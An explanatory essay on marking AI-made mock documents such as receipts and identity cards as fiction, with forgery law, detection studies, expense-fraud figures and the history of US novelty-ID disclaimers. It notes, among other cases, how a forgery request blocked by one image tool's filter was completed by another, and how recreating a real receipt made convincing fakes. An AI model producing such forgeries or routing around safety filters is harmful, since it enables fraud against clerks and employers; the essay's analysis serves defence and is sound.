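# Built-in signs of fiction in AI-made mock documents

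## What a mock document is and how it can be marked

A mock document is an invented document, made on request in the form of a real kind of document, such as a receipt to use in a lesson, a newspaper page for a film, a letter for a novel, or a court file for a training course. People made them with typewriters and printing presses long before AI, but AI systems now produce them in seconds, as text or photorealistic images, for anyone who asks. The person who requests a mock document knows it is invented, but someone who comes across it later may not. Marking it means putting something in or on it that lets that later reader find out.

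A teacher might ask an AI system for a restaurant receipt for a lesson on budgeting, in which the class will add up the items, work out the service charge and decide whether the meal fits a weekly allowance. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned a similar use, "teaching people about financial literacy", after ChatGPT's image generator turned out to be good at fake receipts, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*. The teacher might receive a receipt with soup at $5.50, pasta at $11.00, lemonade at $3.50, a 10 per cent service charge of $2.00 and a total of $22.00.

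### Who is involved

The teacher asks for the receipt, the AI system makes it, and the pupils are the intended audience. During the lesson, the teacher can tell the class that nobody ate this meal. Outside the lesson, people pay out money on the basis of receipts. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, list expense claims, insurance submissions and tax filings among their everyday uses. If a pupil takes the slip home and a relative files it with an employer, an expenses clerk has to decide whether to pay the $22.00. The clerk is the relying reader, meaning the person or system that receives the document and acts on it. A cashier, a program that scans claims or a chatbot that draws on the document for an answer can also be a relying reader. Unlike the teacher and, in effect, the class, the clerk never agreed to the fiction, and never heard the explanation that came with the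 slip.

The philosopher John Searle held that there is "no textual property" that identifies a text as fiction, as quoted in *Narratology and Theory of Fiction* (Martinez and Scheffel, 2003). *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* (Schaeffer, 2012) argues that an author's intention to write fiction takes effect only if signals communicate it. Those signals often appear outside the text, like the word "novel" on a cover, though a competent reader also finds signals within it. A mock receipt is an extreme case because receipts have no cover and hardly any room for hints, so without the lesson around it, it would be a false statement about a meal.

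Under the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits forgery by making a false document intending that someone will use it to induce another person to accept it as genuine and so act to somebody's prejudice. The teacher does not intend this, but the relative who knowingly files the claim does, and commits the separate offence of using a false instrument. A receipt from an invented restaurant can still fall under the Act, because a document is false if it purports to come from a real person when no such person existed. The Act also applies when a machine, rather than a person, responds to the document as genuine. The value of an invented name is therefore practical, because it gives the clerk a chance to notice that the receipt is fictional.

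### Three families of marking

A built-in marker is a feature of a document's own content or format that shows the document is invented. The teacher's receipt, for example, could be headed "The Imaginary Spoon, 12 Nowhere Lane, Exampleton."

A detachable disclaimer states that a document is not real and can be removed while leaving the rest of the document intact. For example, "Sample for classroom use", printed in small type under the total, can be cut off with scissors. Longer documents have the same weakness. In *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write a fictional academic paper on digital forensics and placed one disclaimer on the title page and another at the end. Removing the first and last pages would remove both disclaimers but leave the body of the paper.

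An origin mark is any sign that a machine made the content, whether or not the content is fictional. The simplest is a visible "made with AI" caption. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of how it was made. A statistical watermark is a pattern that a developer creates by biasing the model's choice of words or pixels, so that a detector can test for it. TechRadar quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that all of the company's images include metadata in C2PA, an industry standard format. If ChatGPT drew the teacher's receipt, the original file would therefore have an origin mark, but quite possibly no sign that the meal was invented.

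### Invented and machine-made are different things

An origin mark shows that a machine had a part in making a document, but not whether the document is invented. A restaurant may use an AI system to lay out its genuine receipts, which will then carry an origin mark. A teacher may type an invented receipt by hand, and it will have none. A clerk deciding whether to pay a receipt can learn that it is invented from a built-in marker or a disclaimer, but can't decide from an origin mark alone.

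Readers draw conclusions about truth from origin marks, though studies disagree on how strongly. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish labels about process (how someone made the content) from labels about harm (whether it could mislead). In two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, they showed each participant a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either with or without a label. Every label lowered belief in the post's claims. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain did not equate "AI-generated" with "false" but still rated labelled headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines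 were true. By contrast, in the preprint *It Works When It Works*, which reports two experiments on political images, the label led people to think humans had played less of a part but did not change their judgement of whether the image was true.

None of these experiments used receipts or certificates, so they are only a rough guide to what an expenses clerk would do. But any doubt an origin mark raises is the reader's own inference, and in Altay and Gilardi's data, readers doubted true content too. An office that drafts its own genuine letters with AI would have good reason to stop treating the mark as grounds for doubt. According to MIT Sloan, David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, has suggested that misleading content might need different labels depending on whether AI made it.

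### Kinds of built-in marker

Invented names, places and publications are the most familiar built-in signs of fiction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator of consumer lending, uses several in its sample mortgage form, the *Loan Estimate* (2012). The lender is Ficus Bank, of 4321 Random Boulevard, Somecity, ST 12340, and the applicants live at 123 Anywhere Street, Anytown, ST 12345. No state has the two-letter code "ST". A later version, the University of Florida's *Sample Loan Estimate Form* (2024), has the same bank, boulevard and towns, but different applicants and a date in 2013. A mock article could similarly cite a newspaper that never existed.

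An invented name marks a document only if the reader can tell that it was invented. The applicants on the Florida copy are Michael Jones and Mary Stone, but many real people have those names, so the names alone would not mark the document. The same weakness appears in Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025). ChatGPT would not make an identity card for a resident of a real city in New Jersey, but offered a generic template with a fictional name and a real city. The reporter thought the result unconvincing, but nobody could have known from the name alone that the person did not exist. An address is also a weaker mark when only part of it is invented. A draft of the CFPB's *Closing Disclosure* (2012) keeps Ficus Bank and Anytown but places the town in "MD" (Maryland), so the address looks ordinary to anyone who skims it. A reserved identifier, which is a special case,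 is a number, name or address that an authority has set aside so that it never belongs to a real person or service.

An impossible date, such as 31 February, can mark a document as fictional. A future date only works until that date arrives. A receipt dated 14 May 2031 looks odd in 2026 but will look normal in 2031. A busy clerk may blame a faulty till for an impossible date, so the date is safer alongside an invented name.

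The last place to build in a sign is the format. The teacher could make the receipt fill a full sheet of paper, which no till does, or put a question for the class under each line of the bill. The teacher could also leave fields out or fill them with something else, such as "Exercise 4" where the till number should be. In a blank sample of the CFPB's *Closing Disclosure* (2012), the spaces for the borrower, the lender and the dates are empty and the loan number is ten zeros.

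### How deep a marker goes

Stripping a mock document means altering it so that its markers are gone and it can pass as real. Here, a marker counts as more built-in the more of the document a person must rewrite to remove it. A person can delete the line under the total without rewriting anything, and can fix 31 February by changing a digit or two. Removing the Imaginary Spoon and its address means rewriting the whole heading. If the dishes also bear the town's name and the prices are in a currency that does not exist, almost every line of the receipt must change. A mock news report set in an invented country can likewise require changes in every paragraph.

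Some markings fall between disclaimers and built-in markers. The word "SPECIMEN" in large letters across the prices is worded as a disclaimer, but a person who erases it has to restore the figures underneath, so it works more like a built-in marker. A marking that takes a lot of rewriting to remove may also take a person little work, since an AI system can do the rewriting.

### Who is supposed to notice

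A conspicuous marker, such as the name "Exampleton", is one that its maker expects an ordinary reader to notice without help. A forensic marker is one that only a specialist, a database check or software is likely to find. "Monday 3 March 2026" is forensic because that day was a Tuesday and few clerks will look it up. Zhang and colleagues, whose corresponding author works at the detection company Scam.AI, found both kinds by accident when they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the text of 935 receipts and an OpenAI image model render them as photographs. Some receipts had the conspicuous address "Anytown, USA". The image model also introduced systematic errors into the sums, although the instructions had called for correct ones. Thirty human annotators were better than any of five AI models at seeing visual flaws, but worse than the best two at telling AI receipts from real ones, because those two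 models checked the arithmetic and people do not add up a receipt by eye.

People also see signs of forgery in real documents. In *Can You Trust What You See* (2026), participants called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3 per cent of cases, pointing to creases, warping and crooked alignment, which are normal on thermal paper. A slightly odd layout would probably get lost among such imperfections, so a conspicuous marker on a receipt should be in words.

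A chatbot may rely on a mock document even when it can tell that the content is invented. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), language models of that time could often identify an invented concept when asked directly whether it was real. When given exam-style questions about the same material, they chose the answer "the concept does not exist" much less often.

### The aim, and the evidence for it

A good marker makes a mock document useless as a real one but leaves it fit for its purpose. In the budgeting lesson, wrong sums would be a bad marker because the class is there to check the sums, but a silly restaurant name would do no harm. The CFPB's sample also keeps its figures correct and uses a fictional lender, Ficus Bank. Its monthly payment of $761.78 is exactly what a 30-year loan of $162,000 at 3.875 per cent requires, so a learner can check it. How much marking a document needs depends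 on its forgery risk, which combines how likely someone is to accept it as real with how much harm would follow.

Direct experiments on built-in markers in AI output are scarce. An obvious one would give expenses clerks the same AI-made receipt with and without Exampleton in the heading and count how many pay. The studies above instead tested labels or the ability to detect machine origin. The closest evidence on machine readers comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents built around a false claim. Plausible falsehoods often took hold and survived challenge, while claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, held up poorly. That result concerns training, not a single document that a model reads once, but it gives some reason to prefer a blatant impossibility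 to a believable invention. For human readers, most of the evidence has to come from comparable cases, some much older than AI: novelty identity cards, film banknotes, telephone numbers reserved for drama, and case files that law schools set in invented states.

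## AI-made receipts and identity papers, 2025–2026

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in March 2025. Earlier image generators garbled most lettering, so few people could make usable documents with them. The new one put readable text in the right places, and users soon began posting receipts they had made with it. On 29 March, Deedy Das of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures shared one for a lavish meal at a real San Francisco steakhouse. It had a correct subtotal and a tip calculation, according to Futurism's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Incredible for Creating Fraudulent Documents* (2025), and another user made it more convincing with a filter and food stains. Das also used the model to make prescriptions, including one for the antidepressant Zoloft.

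In April, just after OpenAI opened the tool to free users, an Axios reporter asked it for a receipt for two coffees from Philz, an American chain. ChatGPT's first version had no logo, none of the chain's own names for its coffees, and an address that did not exist. Further prompting made the receipt more believable, and ChatGPT added the real Philz logo on request. It also produced a fake document showing that Apple had hired someone as a software engineer, with a name and a salary. Other users had made cease-and-desist letters, which threaten legal action unless the recipient stops doing something. The researchers and security companies that Axios asked had not yet seen a clear case of fraudsters using the new tool.

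The made-up address on the first Philz receipt was an unplanned built-in marker of fiction. Users could avoid such accidents by starting from a genuine document. According to TechRadar, the most effective method at the time was to have ChatGPT recreate an existing receipt and then change the prices. A fake made this way starts with a real business's name, address and layout.

OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to "give users as much creative freedom as possible", and that it monitored images and acted on those that broke its policies. It also cited teaching financial literacy as a legitimate use and the C2PA metadata in its images as a safeguard. Journalists doubted that the metadata would help much. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that people need a special tool to see it, and TechRadar's writer called exporting an image without it "a one-click job". OpenAI also has an internal tool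 for tracing its images, but that is of little use to an employer checking a suspicious receipt.

### Identity papers

ChatGPT was stricter about identity papers than about receipts. It refused to make the Axios reporter a replica of a New Jersey driver's licence, although it had readily made the Apple job document. False proof of employment might be just as useful as a false licence to someone trying to rent a flat or get a loan, so ChatGPT's different responses to the two requests did not closely match the possible harm.

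Sources disagree about how good the models have become at making identity papers. HyperVerge's *Not All That Looks Real Is Real* claims that many AI-made identity cards and passports shared online are accurate enough to deceive human reviewers and older rule-based checks. HyperVerge sells identity-checking software, so it benefits from alarm about forgeries. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several families of image model, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Nano-Banana. The models imitated the surface appearance of identity documents but failed to reproduce their structural and forensic features. Vinogradov thinks people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that can pass forensic examination.

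These positions are compatible, because a card can fail a forensic examination and still satisfy a hurried reviewer who sees only a photograph of it. Missing security features are therefore not enough to mark a film's mock passport as fiction. They protect a reader who has the training and equipment to look for them, but a hotel receptionist or landlord probably has neither.

In its spring 2025 replies, OpenAI said it would keep refining its policies but named no specific change. Later experiments show that its models and Google's continued to produce forged financial documents. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two AI image tools to alter numbers in genuine receipts and forms. The safety filter of one tool, Ideogram, blocked 83 requests, about one in six of those it received. Most of these involved receipts with real Malaysian business addresses and registration numbers,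 or forms with government content. The researchers then sent the blocked requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which completed all of them, so Ideogram's filter did not prevent the forgeries.

### The fraud figures

The most widely quoted figures come from AppZen, which makes software that checks expense claims. AI-made receipts accounted for none of the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By September the share was about 14 per cent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). That last figure represents 1,471 receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies submitted to claim a total of $148,143, or about $100 per receipt.

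AppZen's 70.8 per cent is a share of the fakes that AppZen itself caught, not of all receipts or all expense fraud, so the PYMNTS headline is wrong. If the 1,471 receipts and the percentage cover the same period, AppZen flagged roughly 2,080 fakes. Neither article gives the total number of receipts. The share could have risen because employees were making more AI receipts or abandoning older methods, or because AppZen's software was getting better at recognising AI images. The starting point of zero is less striking than it looks, since OpenAI released the image tool only that month.

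AI-made fakes were for smaller amounts than the older, template-based kind, which averaged $182. PYMNTS suggests that employees chose low amounts to stay under the limits for automatic approval. Employees may also find it worth faking a receipt for a cheap lunch when it takes under a minute rather than an hour.

Other published figures are weaker evidence of AI-made fraud than their context implies. An ICAEW article about AI-generated receipts mentions that the payments company Ramp flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices in 90 days. PYMNTS reports, however, that the AI involved was Ramp's own checking tool. Neither article says how many of the invoices were AI-made.

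A survey for Emburse, which sells expense-management software, found that four in ten American employees had used AI to generate a fake receipt. Nineteen per cent had invented a purchase, 15 per cent had inflated a real one and 6 per cent had recreated a lost receipt, possibly to claim money they had really spent. PYMNTS describes these as shares of the employees who had made fakes, but they add up to 40 per cent, so they are more likely shares of everyone surveyed. The survey suggests that the practice is common, but Emburse has a commercial interest in a high figure.

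Practitioners disagree about how convincing the fakes are. Chris Juneau of SAP Concur, another expense-software company, said the company tells customers, "Do not trust your eyes." Ian Pay, head of data analytics at ICAEW, said he had yet to see an AI receipt that would fool him. Pay's experience is weak evidence, because people fooled by a receipt do not usually find out.

### Whether people can tell

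Zhang and colleagues report the most favourable result for human readers. Their 30 annotators each rated about 100 receipt images for realism from 1 to 5, spending a median of 14 seconds on each. The researchers decided in advance to count any score of 3 or below as a judgement that the receipt was AI-made; they never asked the annotators which receipts were fake. With that cutoff, the annotators caught 77 per cent of the AI receipts and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the real ones. Counting scores of 4 as well would have raised those figures to 93 and 31 per cent.

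People do worse when they must give a verdict and know that some of the images may be fake. In *Can You Trust What You See*, 136 lay participants each judged ten real and ten synthetic photographs of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8 per cent of the time. On receipts and lists, they missed 29.1 per cent of the synthetic images and rejected just over half of the real ones. The receipt figures are approximate because they come from only 260 judgements and the study used just 20 real images in each category.

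Error rates like these would make a clerk's suspicion almost worthless. If a clerk made the same mistakes as the participants and half the receipts in a pile were synthetic, the clerk would be right about 58 per cent of the time when calling one synthetic. If only one receipt in twenty were synthetic, that figure would drop to about 7 per cent, and nearly every accusation would be against an honest colleague. A real clerk would presumably be less suspicious than people in an experiment about fakes, but would then miss more fakes.

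Images from newer models are also harder to detect. Across all types of photograph, participants recognised 93 per cent of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 52.5 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, about the rate expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues used an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-Image-1, so their 77 per cent figure may already be out of date. In a later experiment, researchers used its successor, GPT-Image-2, to alter totals, dates and transaction numbers in receipts and business forms. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

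Experience with financial documents may not help much either. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar papers, all belonging to one of the researchers. AI agents replaced the owner's name, address and account details with those of three fictitious loan applicants but left the amounts and dates unchanged. Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's file. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the documents.

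The freelancers returned 132 judgements, and only 14 (10.6 per cent) included a concern that matched an actual change. All 14 were about inconsistent identifying numbers, such as an account number that changed partway through a statement. The freelancers also complained about odd backgrounds and cropped-looking transactions, but the genuine statements had the same features.

Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing a forensic marker. Editing had left contradictory numbers in many of the documents, which the researchers knowingly left uncorrected. Reviewers reported the contradiction in 9 of 23 cases when it lay within a single document, and reported a problem in 5 of 78 when it lay between documents. Most readers would therefore probably miss mismatched account numbers meant to show that a file is fictional, at least on a first pass.

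The experiment was very small, and each reviewer saw a different file, so the researchers could not separate a reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the file. They included no genuine documents, so they could not measure how often reviewers would raise false alarms. They also did not follow the applications to a lending decision, and a lender might have caught the forgeries later by contacting the bank.

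### Whether software can tell

Zhang and colleagues also gave their receipts to five AI models, with very uneven results.

| Model | AI receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

Grok 4 detected almost all the fakes, but only because it labelled almost everything fake. Claude reported a wrong total in 97.2 per cent of the AI receipts. The researchers expect such errors to become less common as image models improve, and the steakhouse receipt of March 2025 already had a correct subtotal. They discarded detections based on arithmetic alone to estimate how the models would do against a forger who had corrected the sums. The three highest-scoring models still did surprisingly well, although Grok's result means little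 because it rarely called anything genuine.

The four models in *Can You Trust What You See* had the opposite fault to Grok's. They never labelled a real photograph synthetic in 800 judgements, but on average they detected only 5.9 per cent of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An office that relied on them would make no false accusations but would pay nearly all the claims supported by such images.

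Small alterations to genuine documents are a separate problem from documents that AI makes from scratch. Wu and colleagues produced 4,061 forgeries by changing a single field per document, usually a price, a date or a reference number. The altered area typically covered 0.9 per cent of the image, and each edit took under a second and cost about a cent. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. TruFor, a general forgery detector, scored 0.751, compared with 0.96 on an older test set. DocTamper, a detector trained on documents, fell from 0.98 to 0.563, and GPT-4o scored 0.509.

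If someone used the same technique to correct an impossible date on a mock document, these detectors would often fail to notice.

Readers also cannot count on a model to recognise its own work. GPT-Image-2 classified its own altered documents as genuine nearly 85 per cent of the time, ChannelNews reports, and did worse when given more detailed instructions. The forgery detectors TruFor and DocTamper scored 0.599 and 0.585 on the same documents. AFP found that Gemini also classified a fabricated image of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as a real photograph, although Gemini had generated it. This is a practical problem because a person who receives a mock receipt may well ask a chatbot whether it is real.

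AI-made documents seem to be harder to detect than other AI-made pictures. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, collected 545 existing photographs of real documents and 545 of other subjects, and made AI versions of both by the same methods. Across six detectors, the average AUC was about 7 points lower on documents. When set to accept 95 per cent of real images, DDA, the detector with the best results on ordinary pictures, caught 72.7 per cent of the fakes among those pictures and 59.4 per cent among documents. AI traces in a document tend to be concentrated in a few places, especially where the text is dense, and blank paper offers little evidence. Training detectors on documents closed part of the gap.

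Purpose-built detectors may yet catch up. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77 per cent accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, but this is the developers' own figure and the test was not specific to documents. On an older benchmark of altered receipts, the same detector scored 81.7, the lowest of the four methods compared.

Several of these findings come from people connected to Scam AI, which builds fraud detectors and benefits commercially from evidence that people cannot spot fakes. The company lists the datasets from Zhang and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues among its own, along with a set of GPT-Image-2 forgeries, and the researchers in the loan study work for the company or with it. But the general conclusion does not depend on Scam AI, because it is also supported by the work from Montreal on legal evidence and by that of Fu and colleagues, who are mostly at Chinese universities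 and the technology company Baidu.

### What a fraud needs and a lesson does not

If neither people nor software can reliably recognise a fake by its appearance, anyone deciding whether to pay has to check its content against another source. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends matching the check to the decision. An accountant would compare a screenshot of a transfer with the ledger, and the recipient of an official notice would ask the institution that supposedly issued it. ICAEW suggests looking at the tax and store numbers on a receipt and comparing its time and place with the employee's diary. PYMNTS favours matching receipts to card payments, which would expose an invented purchase even if the image were convincing.

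All of these checks connect the receipt to a real business or a real payment. To pass them, a fraudulent receipt needs a real restaurant in a town the employee visited, and a plausible tax number. A receipt for a budgeting lesson needs none of this, because students can add up a bill from The Imaginary Spoon as easily as one from a steakhouse in San Francisco. If the lesson covers sales tax, the receipt needs a tax rate and an amount, but the tax number can be a row of zeros.

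The restaurant's name, address and tax number are therefore the best places for a built-in marker, because changing them makes almost no difference to the teacher but leaves a fraudster without the details that the checks look for. An AI system could invent these details by default whenever someone asks for a receipt without naming a business. They have to be obviously invented, though. The Decoder tested GPT-4o with a receipt from "The Decoder Bar", and a clerk who had never heard of the site could easily think the bar was real.

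A mock receipt made for a lesson could also work for fraud in offices where nobody checks. If a company automatically approves claims of around $100, it may pay a claim even when the restaurant has an obviously fictional name, such as The Imaginary Spoon. Software could help by reading the address when no person does, but results so far are mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude reported an address problem in 59.5 per cent of the AI receipts and Gemini in 24.7 per cent. The researchers did not independently verify those reports.

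Some requests for real names are also legitimate, such as one from a film-maker whose scene is set in a well-known restaurant, so a system that always refused them would block some honest work. But the Axios test suggests that most users would lose little from a different default. ChatGPT's first attempt at the Philz receipt, with its generic coffees and non-existent address, would have been good enough for teaching children to add up a bill. The reporter had to ask for the changes that made it more useful for a false claim.

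## American novelty identity cards and the disclaimer that came off

For 18 years, American federal law required a disclaimer on privately made identity cards to stop them from passing as official ones. Sellers found ways to supply the disclaimer without leaving it on the card, and Congress repealed the rule in 2000.

### The 1982 rule

Congress passed the rule after three days of Senate hearings on people who used counterfeit identity papers to defraud federal benefit programmes, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Phony Identification and Credentials via the Internet* (2002). The rule became section 1738 of Title 18, the criminal part of the U.S. Code. A companion provision, section 1028, punished people who made or used false identification documents.

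The U.S. Code's *Mailing private identification documents without a disclaimer* (1994), section 1738, applied to anyone in the business of supplying identity documents not issued by a government. Such a seller committed a crime by mailing a card, or sending it across state lines, if it gave the holder's birth date or age and the seller knew it lacked the words "NOT A GOVERNMENT DOCUMENT". The words had to run diagonally across both the front and the back, "clearly and indelibly", in capitals of at least 12-point type. The maximum prison sentence was one year.

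A card that met these terms would have been hard to misuse because the phrase would have crossed most of it on both sides, much like "SPECIMEN" across the prices on a receipt. In a plain typeface at 12 points, the phrase is about two and three-quarter inches long, and a card the size of a driving licence measures four inches from corner to corner.

### Robert Sek's pouch

Robert Sek, a man of about 20 from Austin, Texas, ran a website called The ID Shop, which advertised cards for 19 states. During an investigation that began in December 1999, the subcommittee ordered an Oklahoma driving licence from him for $100, using a false name and a photograph of one of its own investigators. About three weeks later it received a stiff plastic card that was almost identical to a real licence, including the state seal.

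The card came in a clear plastic pouch, sealed on all four sides but not attached to the card. Sheets inside the pouch had "NOT A GOVERNMENT DOCUMENT" printed diagonally in red capitals of about 20-point type, well above the legal minimum. The investigator cut the pouch open with scissors and within seconds had a card with no disclaimer on it.

Sek had taken other precautions. The back of the card had a paragraph in about 2-point type describing it as a novelty, where many genuine cards have their terms and conditions. One customer reported on a message board that a pencil eraser removed it in under five minutes. Buyers also had to sign a promise not to alter or deface the card, but a barman checking ages would never see that promise. The card had one sign of fiction in its own content, the omission of the words "driver's license" from the front, but the barman would have had to notice that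 two words were missing from a card that otherwise looked right.

Sek had copied the wording of section 1738 without meeting its requirements, since the law called for indelible words on the document itself and his were on the pouch. The subcommittee concluded that removable or illegible disclaimers like his violated the section, and that almost none of the identity documents it examined had met the legal standard. Yet it found that nobody had ever been prosecuted specifically under section 1738, perhaps because the offence was only a misdemeanour. It also wrote, rather inconsistently, that the law at the time was insufficient to prosecute Sek and several other sellers.

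The episode is therefore good evidence against removable disclaimers, but it provides little evidence about indelible ones, because hardly any sellers used them and no prosecutor enforced the requirement.

Law-enforcement reports estimated that Sek received 21,000 orders and $1 million between the end of November 1999 and February 2000. Sek told a Florida investigator that he made about 1,000 cards a month, or 12,000 a year, and took in about $600,000 annually. Both accounts work out to around $50 a card, but the official estimate implies about seven times as many cards a month. Investigators who searched his rubbish twice in early 2000 found about 300 envelopes addressed to the shop, which is closer to Sek's figure if each search turned up a few days' post.

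### Who read the disclaimers

The subcommittee found that disclaimers did not discourage sales. Thana Barlee, a student expelled from George Washington University for making and selling fake licences, said he had ignored the notices on the websites he used because such notices were everywhere online. Thomas Seitz, who had used a birth certificate template from the internet to obtain a state identity card in another man's name, testified that the disclaimers he saw "did not deter my actions in any way". Nearly 36 per cent of visitors to fakeidzone.com included the word "fake" in their searches, while fewer than 0.2 per cent searched for "novelty".

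Two offenders and one website are a small sample, and both men were talking about notices on websites rather than on cards. But the finding is hardly surprising, because the buyers already knew that the cards were false, and many wanted them for that reason. The people who would later rely on the cards, such as barmen or bank clerks, needed the disclaimer instead.

People checking novelty identity cards often missed the disclaimer. Lieutenant David Myers, who investigated identity fraud for Florida's alcohol regulator, testified that in hundreds of cases his team had found the word "novelty" somewhere on the card. The word could be so small that reading it took a magnifying glass, and nobody checking the card had the time or ability to find it.

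A false number was more useful to the police in Seitz's case. He scanned his own New Jersey licence, replaced his details with another man's and took a photocopy to a car dealer, who let him drive away in a new car. When the dealer sent the licence number to the state to register the car, it did not match a real licence, and the police found out in less than two weeks. The number was an unintended forensic marker, but the dealer checked it only after handing over the car.

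### The test that replaced the label

The *Internet False Identification Prevention Act of 2000* (U.S. Congress, 2000) became law on 28 December 2000 and took effect 90 days later. It repealed section 1738. In a statement to the Senate, also titled *Internet False Identification Prevention Act of 2000*, Senator Dianne Feinstein (2000) said the bill closed a loophole that had let manufacturers escape liability with disclaimers that "can be easily removed". The Act also extended section 1028 to computer templates for identity documents and to people who put such documents or templates online.

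Instead of requiring a label, Congress added a definition of "false identification document" to section 1028. The present wording, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, dates from 2006. A document meets the definition if all of the following are true:

- It is of a type "intended or commonly accepted for the purposes of identification of individuals".
- Either no government body issued it, or a government body did and someone later altered it "for purposes of deceit".
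- It "appears to be issued by or under the authority of" a government. This can be the federal government, a state or local government, or a foreign one. International governmental bodies also count, as do the organisers of certain major events designated by the President.

Producing such a document knowingly and without lawful authority is an offence if there is a federal connection, such as use of the post or interstate trade. The maximum sentence is normally 15 years if the document appears to be a driving licence, a birth certificate or a federal identity document, and five years for most others. The text is narrower than the subcommittee's summary of the change, which described a ban on producing, possessing or selling any identity document that resembles a government one. Possessing a single false state licence, for example, is not in itself an offence under the section.

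Sek's pouch would be no defence under this definition, because the card inside still appears to come from Oklahoma. It is less clear whether the definition covers a card with a disclaimer in large, indelible words across its face. The subcommittee thought that selling false identification would be illegal even with the full disclaimer, but a card plainly marked as not being a government document might not "appear" to be one. The definition also does not specify whether the card has to convince a barman in poor light or a trained examiner.

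Federal prosecutors brought 166 cases under section 1028 in the 2026 fiscal year up to March, compared with none under section 1738, according to a tally published alongside the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with identification documents* (2009). The two figures are not directly comparable because section 1028 also covers stolen genuine documents and the misuse of other people's details.

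Some novelty cards never needed a disclaimer. The subcommittee set aside websites selling a "Super Secret Agent" card or a "Backseat Driver's License", since neither card was likely to help anyone commit bank fraud. The joke title is a built-in marker, and because it also identifies what the card is for, someone who wanted to use the card as a real licence would have to replace the title.

Small departures from a genuine design are much less safe. Government investigators made law-enforcement badges and credentials that looked little like real ones, then used them to get past security at 21 sites, including the CIA, the FBI and several airports. The guards may not have known what real ones looked like. A mock police card with the wrong colours or an unfamiliar crest could fool people for the same reason.

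### New York's "NOVELTY" rule

New York still bars anyone from making, advertising, selling or distributing a false personal identity document in the state unless it bears the word "NOVELTY", under the N.Y. General Business Law's *False identification documents*. As in the old federal rule, the word must be printed diagonally, clearly and indelibly on both sides, in capitals of at least 12-point type. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $500 for each violation, and each sale counts separately. Someone who sold 1,000 unmarked cards a month in New York, the output Sek claimed, could owe $500,000 for each month's sales.

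The New York label is easier to overlook than the federal one. "NOVELTY" is about three-quarters of an inch long at 12 points, so a thumb could cover it. It is also vaguer, since it does not make clear that no government issued the card.

The New York rule applies to a card that resembles one from the issuer it names, "even though that issuer may be fictitious", so a student card from an invented university also needs the label. This makes sense because a plausible invented name would not warn a bartender that the card is fake. The federal definition covers cards that appear to come from a government, but its wording leaves it unclear whether an invented government counts.

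Complying with the New York rule might not protect a seller from federal prosecution, because a card could have "NOVELTY" on both sides and still appear to be a state driving licence.

### "COPY" on imitation coins

American law on imitation coins also relies on a word, but is much stricter about how the maker applies it. The Hobby Protection Act of 1973 requires makers and importers to mark imitation coins, tokens, medals and paper money "plainly and permanently" with the word "COPY". Imitation political items, such as campaign buttons, must instead show the year they were made, which distinguishes a reproduction of an old button from an original.

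The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, set out the details in its *Rules and Regulations Under the Hobby Protection Act* (1975). The word must be legible and conspicuous, on the front or back of the coin, not the edge. If the material can take a stamp, the maker must sink the letters at least 0.3 millimetres into the surface, or to half the coin's thickness if that is less. The letters must normally be at least 2 millimetres high and the whole word at least 6 millimetres wide. The FTC's *Hobby Protection Act; Imitation Numismatic Items* (1988) allowed smaller lettering on miniature coins. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, showed the same depth requirement in May 2025.

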